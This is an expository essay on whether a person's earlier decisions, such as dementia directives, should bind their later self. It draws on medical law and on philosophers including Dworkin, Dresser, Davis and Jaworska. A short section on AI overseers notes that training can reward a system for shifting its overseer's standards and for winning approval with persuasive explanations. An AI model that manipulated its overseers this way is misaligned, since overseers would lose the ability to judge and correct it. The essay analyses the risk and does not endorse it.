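# Whether a Person's Earlier Values Should Bind Their Later Self

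## What it means for earlier values to bind a later self

People sometimes decide in advance how others should treat them, and later want something else. Philosophers, doctors and courts disagree about whether the earlier decision or the later wish should prevail. Most of the argument concerns medicine, where the answer can determine whether a patient lives. The same conflict can arise wherever people record a judgment that others act on later, including in the supervision of artificial intelligence.

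A sixty-year-old woman who is proud of her intellect writes that she wants no life-prolonging treatment if she ever develops dementia. At seventy-four she has dementia, has forgotten the document, and spends contented days gardening and listening to music. She catches pneumonia, and when a nurse offers her antibiotics, she takes them readily and says she would like to be well again. Her situation follows an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, and much of the philosophical literature centers on patients like her.

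A man with bipolar disorder knows from past episodes that mania makes him refuse his medication. While he is well, he signs a statement asking his doctors to treat him during his next manic episode, whatever he says then. Some months later he becomes manic and refuses treatment.

An engineer takes a job reviewing an AI system's work. Before he starts, he writes down that the system must never alter a customer's records without asking. After a year of working with it every day, he routinely approves such changes and thinks his old rule was fussy.

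Here, "earlier self" and "later self" mean the same human being before and after a change of values. The terms do not imply an answer to the disputed philosophical question of whether the two are one person.

### Authority and evidence

An earlier decision can have binding authority or evidential weight. It has binding authority when it determines what others do even if the later self now wants something else. It has evidential weight when it is only a sign of what is true, good or wanted, which other signs can outweigh. In medical ethics, precedent autonomy is the claimed right to have one's earlier competent decisions respected after losing competence.

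In the case of the woman with pneumonia, binding authority and evidential weight can lead to different decisions. If her directive has binding authority, her doctor checks that it covers antibiotics and dementia, then withholds the drug. Her contentment does not change this, because she wrote the directive to govern exactly this situation. If the directive has only evidential weight, the doctor uses it to help judge what would be good for her now. It is strong evidence, since she knew herself well and had thought about the matter. But she wrote it fourteen years ago, before she had lived with dementia, and she now evidently enjoys her life and is willing to swallow the tablets. Weighing all this, the doctor may well treat her.

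Treating an earlier decision as binding and treating it as evidence of the person's wishes often lead to the same outcome, because the evidence can be strong enough to decide the matter alone. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, a guide to the law of England and Wales, notes that a refusal of treatment that fails the legal formalities may still indicate the patient's wishes so strongly that it should dictate the outcome. But enough contrary evidence will always defeat a decision that has only evidential weight, whereas a binding decision stands until one of the conditions on its authority fails.

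European law allows a patient's earlier wishes either to bind doctors or only to be considered. Under the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine, doctors must take those wishes into account, but according to the convention's *Explanatory Report* they need not always follow them, for instance when the patient spoke long ago and medicine has since advanced. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, surgeons had given a Jehovah's Witness a transfusion despite her written refusal. According to the summary by the court's Registry, each state has discretion over whether to make directives legally binding. England and Wales have done so through the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which gives a valid and applicable advance refusal the same effect as one the patient makes, with capacity, when the question of treatment arises.

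### Capacity and advance directives

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Under the part of the Act headed *Persons who lack capacity*, a person has capacity only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice by some means. She must also understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. The information can be explained in simple language or with pictures, and a person who can retain it only briefly may still have capacity.

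Someone can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. A patient may be unable to choose between complicated treatments but still able to decide about everyday matters. Having capacity also doesn't require choosing sensibly, and Ruck Keene stresses that people may refuse treatment for reasons that are unwise or that go against every instinct of the professionals around them.

Philosophical accounts of capacity are similar to the legal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice as the usual components, and reports that some writers add values. That addition matters here because a person can keep abilities such as understanding and reasoning while coming to care about quite different things. If capacity consists only of such abilities, an assessment of capacity will not detect the change.

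An advance directive is a statement in which a person with capacity sets out how others should treat her after she has lost it. Some directives name a person to make the decisions. Others, often called living wills, specify treatments or principles. The English "advance decision" is narrower than either, since it can only refuse treatment and never demand it. The conditions on it are typical of what lawyers look for, and they fall under three heads:

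- **Existence.** The maker was at least eighteen and had capacity at the time. In a 2012 case about a woman with severe anorexia who had signed a refusal of life-prolonging treatment, the judge required clear evidence of capacity and held that courts should not uphold such a refusal where the evidence is doubtful.
- **Validity.** The maker has not withdrawn the decision while she had capacity. She has not since given anyone a lasting power of attorney, a formal authority to decide on her behalf, over the same treatment. And she has done nothing else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.
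- **Applicability.** The maker now lacks capacity, and the treatment and circumstances are the ones she specified. There are no reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which she did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision. If the treatment sustains life, she must also have put the refusal in writing, signed it before a witness who signs too, and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk.

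Nothing in the Act makes a decision lapse with age, so a refusal can in theory run indefinitely.

The formal conditions can determine whether a document has authority or is only evidence. Before surgery in 2011, a man whom the court called D gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a life of much reduced quality. He then suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Ruck Keene recounts that everyone in the proceedings accepted that the letter could not count as an advance decision because nobody had witnessed it. It could still serve as evidence of what D wanted. The missing witness had no bearing on how well D knew his own mind. The requirement exists for other reasons, such as preventing people from locking themselves into refusals they would later like to take back but no longer can.

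### Value change and what resembles it

A person may give a different answer later even though their values have not changed. A person's values change when what they care about changes, or how much they care about it. Religious conversion is a clear example. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a patient had refused blood transfusion as a Jehovah's Witness and then turned to Islam, which removed the conviction behind the refusal. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the High Court confirmed in the same case that a competent refusal otherwise stays binding after the patient loses competence.

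New information can change which choice best serves a person's values without changing the values themselves. Suppose a patient refuses an operation because it kills one person in five, and surgeons then reduce the death rate to one in two hundred. If she now accepts, she still cares about her survival as much as she did before. English law treats this kind of change separately from conversion. A directive is inapplicable if circumstances arise that its maker did not foresee, and invalid if the maker acts in a way that is at odds with her fixed decision.

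Weakness of will is different because the person acts against a judgment he still holds. A man who has resolved to stop drinking and takes a glass at a party still values sobriety as much as he did, and the next morning he will probably repeat the resolution. Mania is harder to classify. During the episode, the man in the second case may sincerely believe that he needs no treatment, so his refusal may involve false belief and a temporary shift in what matters to him, as well as a failure to act on his own judgment.

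Finally, answers vary at random. Researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices often build this into their models. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice *c* is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here *U*(*c*) is the value of the choice by the person's own standards, 𝔼 marks an expected value, and β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to choosing the best option every time. Suppose the engineer must approve or reject an action, approval is slightly better by his own standards, and β times the difference in expected value equals 1. He will then approve with a probability of about 73%. If he judges the same action twice, independently,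 his verdicts will differ about 39% of the time, even though his values have not changed. One reversed verdict is therefore poor evidence of value change. A lasting shift over many similar cases is much better evidence, though new information could also cause such a shift.

Choices alone may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that, even if an observer favours simpler models of how people decide, the observed behaviour can fit absurd hypotheses as well as sensible ones, including the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. An observer who wants to distinguish a lapse from a change of heart must also consider the reasons the person gives, whether he regrets the choice, and how he responds to new facts.

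Telling these explanations apart is worthwhile because they call for different responses. If only the facts have changed, the earlier self would presumably have agreed with the later one, so there is no conflict to settle. If the person's answers vary at random, we can ask again and average them. After a lapse, the person still holds the earlier judgment. But if the person's values have changed, the two selves really disagree, each with a considered view and neither obviously mistaken about the facts.

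### Overseers of AI systems

An overseer is a person whose judgments developers use to train, approve or correct an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, overseers compare the system's outputs and pick the better ones. Developers fit a numerical scoring rule, called a reward function, to those choices and adjust the system until it scores well. Other overseers approve particular actions before the system takes them, or review its work afterwards. Developers rely on human judgment because nobody knows how to write down what people value precisely enough for a machine to follow. A prominent approach therefore defines values in terms of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that approach and would have AI systems meet normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant. But they want the people affected to negotiate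 and agree on those standards, so setting them still requires human judgment.

A standard of this kind becomes unreliable if the system it is used to supervise can change it. Suppose the engineer approved 70% of the system's actions in his first month and approves 95% a year later. The system may have improved, or his standards may have drifted towards whatever it does, and the approval rate would be the same either way. Training can make this worse, because rewarding approval also rewards whatever wins it, including explanations that make an overseer easier to please. One limitation of matching an AI system to one person's preferences, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that the meaning of "alignment" becomes unclear once those preferences change. One remedy is to hold the system to unexposed judgments, which overseers recorded before extended interaction with AI. But the engineer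 may also have learned something during the year, and relying on his earlier judgments would preserve his inexperience as well as his independence. If developers enforced such judgments permanently, the result would be lock-in, where one set of values is entrenched and later, possibly better values cannot replace it. Medical law offers no ready answer either, because an advance decision has no force while its maker has capacity, as the engineer still does.

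### Four answers

Ronald Dworkin and others would follow the choice a person made while competent. They argue that it expresses her own view of what makes her life good, and that it keeps its authority after she can no longer hold that view. Rebecca Dresser and Agnieszka Jaworska, among others, would follow the present person, and reply that carers must serve the interests and values the patient has now. A third approach, which draws on Jeff McMahan's work, weighs the selves against each other by how closely their psychology connects them and how much each has at stake. Defenders of Ulysses contracts, in which a person asks others to overrule his later refusal or request, would let the earlier self bind the later one only against lapses he foresaw, such as refusing medication during mania.

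## The case for following the earlier competent choice

The best-known argument for letting the earlier self decide comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, based it on the right to autonomy, and in *Life's Dominion* (1993) he added an argument from the patient's own good. The argument from autonomy has five steps:

1. Competent adults have a right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions that go against their interests.
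2. They have this right because it lets each of them shape a whole life by his or her own values.
3. A decision about how one is to be treated in dementia is a decision about the shape of a whole life.
4. A person with serious dementia has lost the ability that the right protects, so nothing she says now can cancel what she decided earlier.
5. Her carers must therefore follow her earlier decision, even against her present wishes.

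The argument also assumes that the patient with dementia is the same person who made the decision. Some philosophers deny this, and Dworkin accepted that if they were right he would have to give up many of his conclusions.

### Why people may decide for themselves

A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life. A patient who will die unless surgeons amputate his legs may refuse the operation because he would rather die soon than live without legs. Doctors must respect such choices even when they think them disastrous, and the reason is not obvious.

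One popular answer, which Dworkin calls the evidentiary view, is that people generally know their own interests better than anyone else does. Doctors and officials often feel sure that someone has misjudged what is good for him, but they are usually wrong. People therefore do better in the long run if everyone has a right to decide for themselves than if others step in whenever they feel sure.

Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because the right to autonomy also protects choices that people think are bad for them. Many smokers believe smoking is bad for them and wish they didn't smoke, yet nobody may stop them from smoking in private. A patient may turn down treatment he knows he needs so that others can have it. If the right existed to protect people's welfare, we would have no reason to extend it to these cases. A defender of the evidentiary view could reply that officials can't reliably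 tell reluctant smokers from contented ones, so leaving them all alone may still do the most good. That reply doesn't explain the case of the patient, who knows he is putting other people's interests above his own. Dworkin claims that the point of autonomy is largely independent of welfare, not that welfare is irrelevant.

Dworkin's own answer is the integrity view, which holds that autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping his life according to a coherent sense of character, conviction and interest. A particular decision matters because of its place in that life. We let someone choose death over amputation because we accept his right to live by his own values, even if we don't share them. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin says a person creates his life as much as an artist creates a painting or a poem. He adds that we should honor the activity of leading a life, and not judge people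 for beauty or style as we judge paintings.

Most lives are less coherent than this argument suggests. People act on whims, give in to temptation and hold conflicting values, and some who are otherwise fanatical about their health still smoke. Dworkin replies that the right to autonomy protects the capacity to direct one's life by values one has recognized and chosen, whether one uses that capacity well or badly. So a competent person keeps the right even when a particular choice is out of character.

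The evidentiary and integrity views have different consequences for advance directives. On the evidentiary view, a directive about dementia is at most weak evidence, so it deserves little deference. Its author has never lived with dementia, and her preferences will almost certainly have changed by the time it applies. The woman in the first section who refused life-prolonging treatment at sixty was an expert on her life at that age, but not on her life at seventy-four.

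On the integrity view, the directive is binding because the woman was deciding what kind of life she wanted to have led. She could decide that she did not want her life to end in dementia without knowing how dementia would feel. But if she refused treatment only because she expected to be miserable, her decision rested on a factual mistake. Graham (2020) points out in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* that holding people to uninformed decisions does not respect their autonomy. The integrity view is therefore most convincing when the person who wrote the directive would have refused treatment even knowing she would be content.

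### What serious dementia takes away

The fourth step of the argument depends on what kind of ability the patient has lost. Dworkin means the ability to see a decision in the context of a whole life and to judge it by a coherent conception of that life, which is more general than legal capacity for a particular choice. A person with mild dementia can still have this ability. If her choices are fairly stable, fit the character of her earlier life and are no more inconsistent than other people's, she is still in charge of her life and keeps her right to autonomy.

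She loses that right when her choices systematically contradict each other or show no coherent character. Dworkin adds that she may "perhaps" also lose it if they break radically with her earlier values. The "perhaps" matters because competent people also break radically with their past, and nobody thinks a religious convert has lost his autonomy. A change of values alone cannot show that someone has lost the capacity to direct her life, or no one could exercise autonomy by changing direction. The better sign is the loss of any stable view of how one's life should go.

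On Dworkin's account, someone who can't follow a complicated medical choice may still be in charge of her life, and while she is, her present decisions can replace her earlier ones. His argument does not support enforcing a directive against a patient merely because she failed a capacity test for one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most accounts of this kind require a much more general loss of capacity before the earlier self's decisions take precedence. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts a threshold but sets it lower, so that a patient who can still value things keeps authority over her care.

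Some patients are lucid at intervals and want something different each time. Dworkin denies that they have autonomy during those intervals, because the ability to give a life structure is one that a person has over a stretch of time. Patients who have lost this ability still have a right to beneficence, meaning that their carers must act in their best interests. Their wishes may matter a great deal in working out what those interests are, but the patients no longer have a competent person's right to decide against those interests.

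### The Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood

Someone could accept the integrity view and still hold that the right to autonomy covers only what a person decides now. Dworkin grants that it normally does. To explain why, and to show that there are exceptions, he imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a formal document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one out of weakness. Like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, the Witness wants others to hold him to his earlier decision.

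Suppose a man who signed a document refusing blood transfusions is still competent when he needs one, and he pleads for it. Dworkin thinks that respecting his autonomy does not require doctors to ignore the plea. One possible explanation is that the document was only ever evidence of what he would want when the time came, and his plea is better evidence. In that case, precedent autonomy is an illusion. The other possible explanation is that he is exercising the same right he used when he signed, so his new decision replaces the old one.

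Suppose the accident that makes the transfusion necessary also deranges the Witness, and he demands blood. Doctors can give it to him without violating his autonomy if only his present wishes count. But if only a new exercise of autonomy can replace his earlier decision, the document refusing blood still stands, because he is in no state to exercise autonomy. Dworkin judges that giving the Witness blood violates his autonomy if he will then recover his senses and be appalled at a treatment he considers worse than death. Doctors can't explain this violation by saying that he still objects deep down, as they might say of a sleeping Witness, because he is awake and asking for blood.

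Dworkin changes the case again to test whether the verdict depends on the man's future regret rather than his derangement. This time the Witness is competent, finds at the critical moment that he wants to live, and will certainly be appalled at his decision tomorrow. Dworkin would give him the blood, so predicted regret is not enough to override a competent request. In the deranged man's case, regret matters only because it confirms that he had not changed his mind before the accident.

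Dworkin needs the comparison to show that derangement by itself can defeat a request. It shows only that future regret by itself can't, because the deranged Witness will also regret the transfusion. Someone might think that doctors may refuse him only because he is both deranged and going to regret it. A better test would be a Witness whom the accident leaves permanently deranged, and who would live contentedly after a transfusion and never regret it. Dworkin must say that giving this man blood also violates his autonomy. People who agreed about the man who recovers may well hesitate here, and this is the case that resembles dementia, because patients with dementia do not recover and regret their treatment.

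Dworkin has another argument that doesn't depend on the possibility of recovery. People who care about the shape of their lives care about how those lives end. A person who doesn't want doctors to prolong her life in dementia objects because she thinks it would compromise the character of her life as a whole. If her decision lapsed as soon as her mind failed, she would have no control over the period that worries her most. This argument is only as strong as the integrity view. Anyone who thinks autonomy protects control over each present moment, not over a whole life, will regard the loss of control as an unavoidable result of losing competence.

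### An actual decision and no change of mind

Dworkin places two conditions on precedent autonomy. The patient must actually have decided in advance about the circumstances she is now in, and she must not have changed her mind while she was still in charge of her own life.

Dworkin's requirement of an actual decision conflicts with a common legal practice. Where no directive exists, courts and families often use "substituted judgment", asking what the patient would have decided if he were competent. In *In re Spring*, a 1980 Massachusetts case, a family persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous, had loved physical activity, and would not want to live without it. Dworkin rejects the view, held by many writers, that such reconstructions respect the patient's autonomy. He argues that autonomy lets a person make his own life but gives other people no right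 to make for him the life they think fits him best. What a patient would have wanted may be relevant to his interests, but it is not an exercise of his right to decide.

Few patients meet this condition. Dworkin himself says that precedent autonomy plays no part in the care of the great majority of people with dementia, because they never made such a decision. Graham reports that only about 25% to 30% of people have an advance directive, even where researchers have run educational programs to promote directives. Existing directives tend to be general, and some are internally inconsistent.

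Even a directive that looks specific can leave the crucial point open. *New VSED Advance Directive* (Pope, Brodoff and colleagues, 2025) describes Margot Bentley, a Canadian nurse who had seen many patients with Alzheimer's disease and regularly said that she did not want to end up like them. In 1991 she wrote that she wanted "no nourishment or liquids" if she developed an incurable illness. She later developed Alzheimer's, and her nursing home fed her by spoon for years while her daughters pleaded with the home and the courts to stop. Bentley had not mentioned feeding by spoon or by hand, or explained what her carers should do if she kept opening her mouth and swallowing. Under Dworkin's condition, the more her family and doctors must fill in for her, the weaker the claim that she made the decision herself, even if it is easy to believe that she would have refused the food.

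The condition about changes of mind explains why religious conversion matters. The former Jehovah's Witness in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* converted while still competent, so her old refusal has no authority under Dworkin's theory. In contrast, Pope and colleagues argue that a patient with advanced dementia who happily reaches for a cup of soup has not revoked her directive, because revoking something requires understanding what one is revoking. Nor has she changed her mind in the ordinary sense, which would require a new attitude or belief about surviving into advanced dementia, rather than just a desire for soup.

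This is persuasive about patients in the last stages of the disease, but it doesn't show that the desire has no moral importance. Pope and colleagues themselves describe the situation as a morally significant conflict. A desire that doesn't cancel a decision can still be a reason to set that decision aside.

### Margo

Dworkin's argument is most controversial when the patient is happy. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know a woman with Alzheimer's disease and wrote about her under the name Margo. She was middle-aged and sociable, plainly enjoyed her life, and expressed no wish to die. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin imagines that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a directive saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she should receive only palliative care and no treatment for any other life-threatening illness.

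Suppose Margo now catches pneumonia. Her directive is an actual decision about her present condition, and she never withdrew it while she was competent. If she has lost the general ability to direct her life, respect for her autonomy requires her doctors to withhold antibiotics. Her happiness does not change this, just as a competent patient's good prospects do not entitle doctors to treat that patient against her will.

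Dworkin had already admitted in 1986 that his argument has "austere consequences". He considered a case even harder than Margo's, in which a patient pleads for life-prolonging care, and concluded that the patient's right to autonomy "unambiguously" requires others to deny the plea. He knew this would outrage many people. He wrote that we may be unable to bring ourselves to refuse, or may think it inhumane to refuse anyone who pleads for life, or may have other good reasons to give the treatment. But he held that we would then be violating the patient's autonomy and should not call it respect for autonomy. So his argument is about what autonomy requires, and other considerations may still outweigh it.

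### The argument from the patient's own good

An obvious reason to treat Margo is that it would be good for her. In 1986 Dworkin left open whether a patient's best interests are those of the present moment or of a whole life. He later answered the question by distinguishing two kinds of interests.

Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, so they depend on what a person can enjoy now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a childhood interest in playing with dolls, which there is no point in satisfying once the dolls stop being fun. Critical interests are interests in one's life going well by one's own standards of a good life, and they don't depend on experience in the same way. A parent wants her child to prosper, not just to believe that the child is prospering. A sailor wants his beautiful wooden boat to survive,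 and on Dworkin's view it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies.

Graham explains how Dworkin applies this distinction to dementia. People who depend on others for care have a right to decisions that serve their best interests. Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests. But she also still has critical interests, although she can no longer think about her life as a whole or form a new opinion of how it should go. Her carers must therefore judge those interests as she judged them while she was competent. Since critical interests matter more to how well a life goes, following the directive is better for her overall.

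If this is right, concern for Margo's welfare supports the same decision as respect for her autonomy. A doctor who gives her the antibiotics cannot claim to be overruling her past choice for her own good. He would need another justification, such as his own unwillingness to let a contented woman die. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, rejects this conclusion and argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death while patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them.

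The argument from autonomy requires an actual decision by the patient, whereas the argument from beneficence requires only some knowledge of what she cared about, which her family may be able to supply. The argument from beneficence can therefore also guide the care of the many people who never wrote a directive. When there is a directive, this argument treats it as evidence of the patient's critical interests, and better evidence could outweigh the directive. It supports following the earlier self's values without making the earlier self's decisions binding.

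The weakest step is the ranking of interests, because critical interests may usually be more important than experiential ones without each of them outweighing every experiential interest. For example, a man who took pride all his life in enduring pain without drugs might sign a directive refusing painkillers in all circumstances, then develop advanced dementia, break his hip and beg for relief. A strict ranking implies that leaving him in agony is best for him. Few people would accept that, and if his pain can outweigh his stoicism, then Margo's enjoyment of life might outweigh her earlier horror of dementia. Whether it does depends on how much each interest matters to her, which the distinction between the two kinds of interests cannot settle.

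More recent defenders of dementia directives have dropped the strict ranking. Pope and colleagues, an American group made up mostly of lawyers, helped draft a directive for people who want carers to stop feeding them by hand in advanced dementia. They argue that one need not accept that critical interests always win, only that values a person formed with considerable thought reflect who she is better than a momentary wish to eat or drink. They also base the right on ownership rather than on the shape of a life story. On their view, people own their bodies and their whole lives, not only moments of those lives. This defense is more modest than Dworkin's and easier to accept, but it also supports less, because Margo has a settled and apparently happy way of life rather than just a momentary wish.

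Pope and colleagues also argue that some people with dementia might live longer if they could trust others to follow their directives. They describe two women with dementia, one of them a palliative care physician, who ended their lives while they still had capacity, although they knew they were giving up good time. According to Pope and colleagues, people in such cases act partly out of fear that nobody will honor a directive later. This gives even those who doubt Dworkin's theory a practical reason to enforce directives reliably. However, two cases can't show how many people would wait, and the competent person gets the peace of mind while any harm falls on the later self.

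### Whose preference is it now?

Dworkin argues that a past decision can keep its authority even if the patient no longer wants what she chose. The philosopher John K. Davis asks the prior question of whether the preference behind that decision still exists. *The Concept of Precedent Autonomy* (Davis, 2002) begins with a patient who never rejected her earlier preference but can no longer understand it. It seems absurd to respect her autonomy by giving her something she does not want.

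Davis's answer depends on the reasons behind the preference, which he regards as part of the preference itself and not merely support for it. When those reasons disappear, so does the preference. Suppose a novelist refuses a drug because it would cloud her mind while she finishes her last book. Once dementia has made writing impossible, the drug can no longer interrupt the book, and her refusal has lost its content. Her carers can then give her the drug without overriding any preference on which the refusal was based. The case is different for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood because he believes that God forbids it. If God does forbid it, the prohibition holds whether or not he can still understand it.

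This test does not automatically settle Margo's case. If she wanted to die because dementia would stop her from doing her work properly, that reason may have lapsed when she stopped working. If she thought that a life without understanding was degrading in itself, her reason applies precisely because she has lost her understanding. Doctors would need to know why she signed the directive, and many directives don't include reasons. Davis concludes that respect for autonomy sometimes requires us to follow former preferences, but he makes their authority depend on more than Dworkin's two conditions.

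When a patient's earlier and later preferences conflict, *Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking*, an earlier work by Davis, recommends following her "most-inclusive" preference, the one she preferred to satisfy over its competitors. For a competent person, this is nearly always the latest preference, because she formed it with the older one in mind, but it may be an earlier one for someone whose abilities are declining.

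Davis later developed this into an account with three preferences. Suppose a woman wants no antibiotics if she develops dementia. Years later, with dementia, she wants to take them. While she was competent, she also wanted her doctors to follow her original refusal even if she later came to want the antibiotics. Only this third preference takes the other two into account. According to Davis, respecting her autonomy means following it, even though she no longer holds it. In his view, we can respect a wish long after the person has stopped having it, just as we can celebrate an event long after it happened.

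This gives Dworkin's side a better reply to the claim that only present preferences count. The woman's earlier preference was about whether her directive should prevail over a later wish to the contrary, while her present wish is only for the tablets. The reply works only if she considered that she might later disagree, and most people who write directives probably don't think about how they would want others to treat a contented later self who disagrees. The form that Pope and colleagues helped to draft deals with this by having people state what their carers should do if they later seem to ask for food or drink. They can tell their carers to keep withholding it, or to give just enough to prevent discomfort from hunger or thirst.

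Preferences about conflicts can change too. A patient with moderate dementia may understand that she once refused treatment, be glad that nobody has followed her instructions yet, and want people to listen to her now. She then has a competing preference about the conflict, and Davis needs another reason to favor the older one. Dworkin would ask whether she is still in charge of her life. So Davis's three-preference account can't entirely replace a judgment about competence.

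The same structure sometimes gives the later self authority. A delirious patient fights off the doctors treating her infection, recovers, and is grateful that they ignored her. Her abilities were rising, so the preference that took both sides into account came afterwards. On Davis's view, doctors can respect her autonomy by acting on a preference she doesn't have yet. Chwang, in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argues that if consent beforehand can make an intervention permissible, as everyone agrees, then consent afterwards can too. This could matter for research on emergency patients, who often can't consent in advance.

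Later consent is harder to rely on than earlier consent, because the intervention may have caused it. The delirious patient's gratitude is good evidence, since treating an infection restores her judgment without changing what she values. If a sect holds a man against his will and he thanks its leaders a year later, he has also consented afterwards. But his thanks do not justify what the leaders did to him, because they may have instilled the values that make him grateful.

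## The case for following the person as they are now

Walsh observes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that clinicians tend to give weight to what patients want after dementia begins, while the standard view among philosophers favors following the advance directive. Two of Dworkin's critics think the clinicians are broadly right, for different reasons. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argues that carers should serve the interests a patient has now, however little she understands. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients with dementia still have values, and that those values have the authority Dworkin gives to the earlier self.

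Dresser and Jaworska can agree about Margo, who plainly enjoys her life, but they disagree about patients in the last stage of Alzheimer's. A woman who can feel warmth and discomfort but no longer values anything still has present interests, and Dresser would let those interests guide the woman's care. On Jaworska's 1999 view, the woman's earlier values regain their authority at that point.

### Present interests

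Dresser argued in a 1986 article that treatment decisions concern the patient's future. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a surrogate, who decides on a patient's behalf, has to choose how the patient's life should go from now on. It may be sad that some of the patient's old interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can put that right by acting on them today.

Dworkin would answer that people can satisfy past interests, for example by preserving a dead sailor's boat. So Dresser also needs to show that the old interests no longer belong to the patient. She argues that patients' interests always depend on their physical and mental capacities. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, quotes her claim that it is "nonsense" to think dignity, privacy and bodily integrity affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments.

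Franklin-Hall tests such claims on a man he calls Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives contentedly in a care home. Mr. Amato walks around the common areas half undressed and has little privacy in his room. The staff allow this because he doesn't seem to mind. His children are upset because he used to think privacy and propriety were essential to a dignified life. If only present interests count, nothing bad is happening to Mr. Amato. Many people will side with the children, and if they are right, a value can matter to someone's welfare after he has stopped caring about it. But dressing Mr. Amato would hardly burden him, whereas following Margo's directive would lead to her death. Someone can therefore think that old values count for something and still agree with Dresser about Margo.

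The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins has a more general argument for protecting contented patients. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) attributes to her the view that nothing is good for a person, with or without dementia, unless it improves her experience at the time or she judges it good at the time. Dying of pneumonia would not improve Margo's experience, and she no longer identifies with the reasons she once had for wanting it. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins rejects three ways of using a patient's past desires to show that death is in her best interests. If she is right, Dworkin loses his argument from the patient's own good but keeps his argument from autonomy. A doctor who let Margo die would then be acting against her interests out of respect for her earlier choice.

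Defenders of directives deny that everything good or bad for a person must be felt at some particular time. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* presents the view that a life's length can harm it, whether or not the person suffers. This view will appeal most to people who think of their lives as wholes, which many people may not do. Someone can have firm views about how to treat her friends without any plan for how her life should end. Franklin-Hall generally gives a person's broader values more weight, but he makes an exception for idle notions about the good life that she has considered less carefully than her everyday values. A directive based on such notions has a weak claim to outrank her present contentment. The claim is much stronger if she wrote the directive after years of thought.

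Dresser also doubts that people understand what they are signing. Byers reports her argument that nobody can know before dementia begins how their values and appreciation of life will change. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, add that people who write directives rely on a public image of dementia as a monster that destroys the person. This image comes from the most severe cases, but the disease affects people differently. Some patients lose words, while others lose most of their memories.

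Pope and colleagues reply that people who write directives against hand feeding often do so because they have watched others live for years with advanced dementia. The losses they fear are real, since patients at the latest stages cannot bathe, dress or feed themselves. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* adds that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, so it would be paternalistic to discard Margo's directive because she was unsure what dementia would be like. She may even have known that people with dementia can be happy, and put her critical interests first anyway.

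A competent patient who refuses treatment in ignorance can usually reconsider as she learns more, at least until the consequences become irreversible. Margo, by contrast, learned what her life with dementia was like only when she could no longer use that knowledge to revise her directive. Her ignorance is a better reason for caution than ordinary uncertainty, but that reason would not apply to someone who was well informed. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, separates the question of whether someone can foresee life with dementia from the question of whether, if she can, she has authority over her later self. A nurse who had spent decades on a dementia ward might satisfy Dresser that she understood her directive. Dresser could still object that following it would harm her when she was a contented patient, for the sake of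 values she no longer grasped.

### Patients who still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's theory but disputes his beliefs about patients with dementia. Dworkin assumes in his argument from the patient's good that they can no longer form critical interests, and in his argument from autonomy that they have lost the capacity for it. Jaworska rejects both assumptions because she thinks the ability to value is what matters in each case, and many patients keep that ability.

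She distinguishes a value from a mere desire by how the person regards the prospect of losing it. Someone who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop. They can usually give a reason for valuing it that connects it with other things they consider good, and they treat the value as open to criticism and revision. Their values also tend to affect what makes them proud or ashamed. A woman who stops craving ice cream need not think she has lost anything, but if she imagines no longer caring about her children, she thinks something would have gone badly wrong.

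One woman whom Jaworska discusses did not know what day it was, remembered nothing new and got lost on the way to the bathroom. Yet Sergeant (2024) recounts in *The problem of value change* that she wanted to volunteer for research because she believed she should "help her fellow man". She may have lacked the conception of her life as a whole that Dworkin requires for autonomy, but she had a moral reason for volunteering and could state it.

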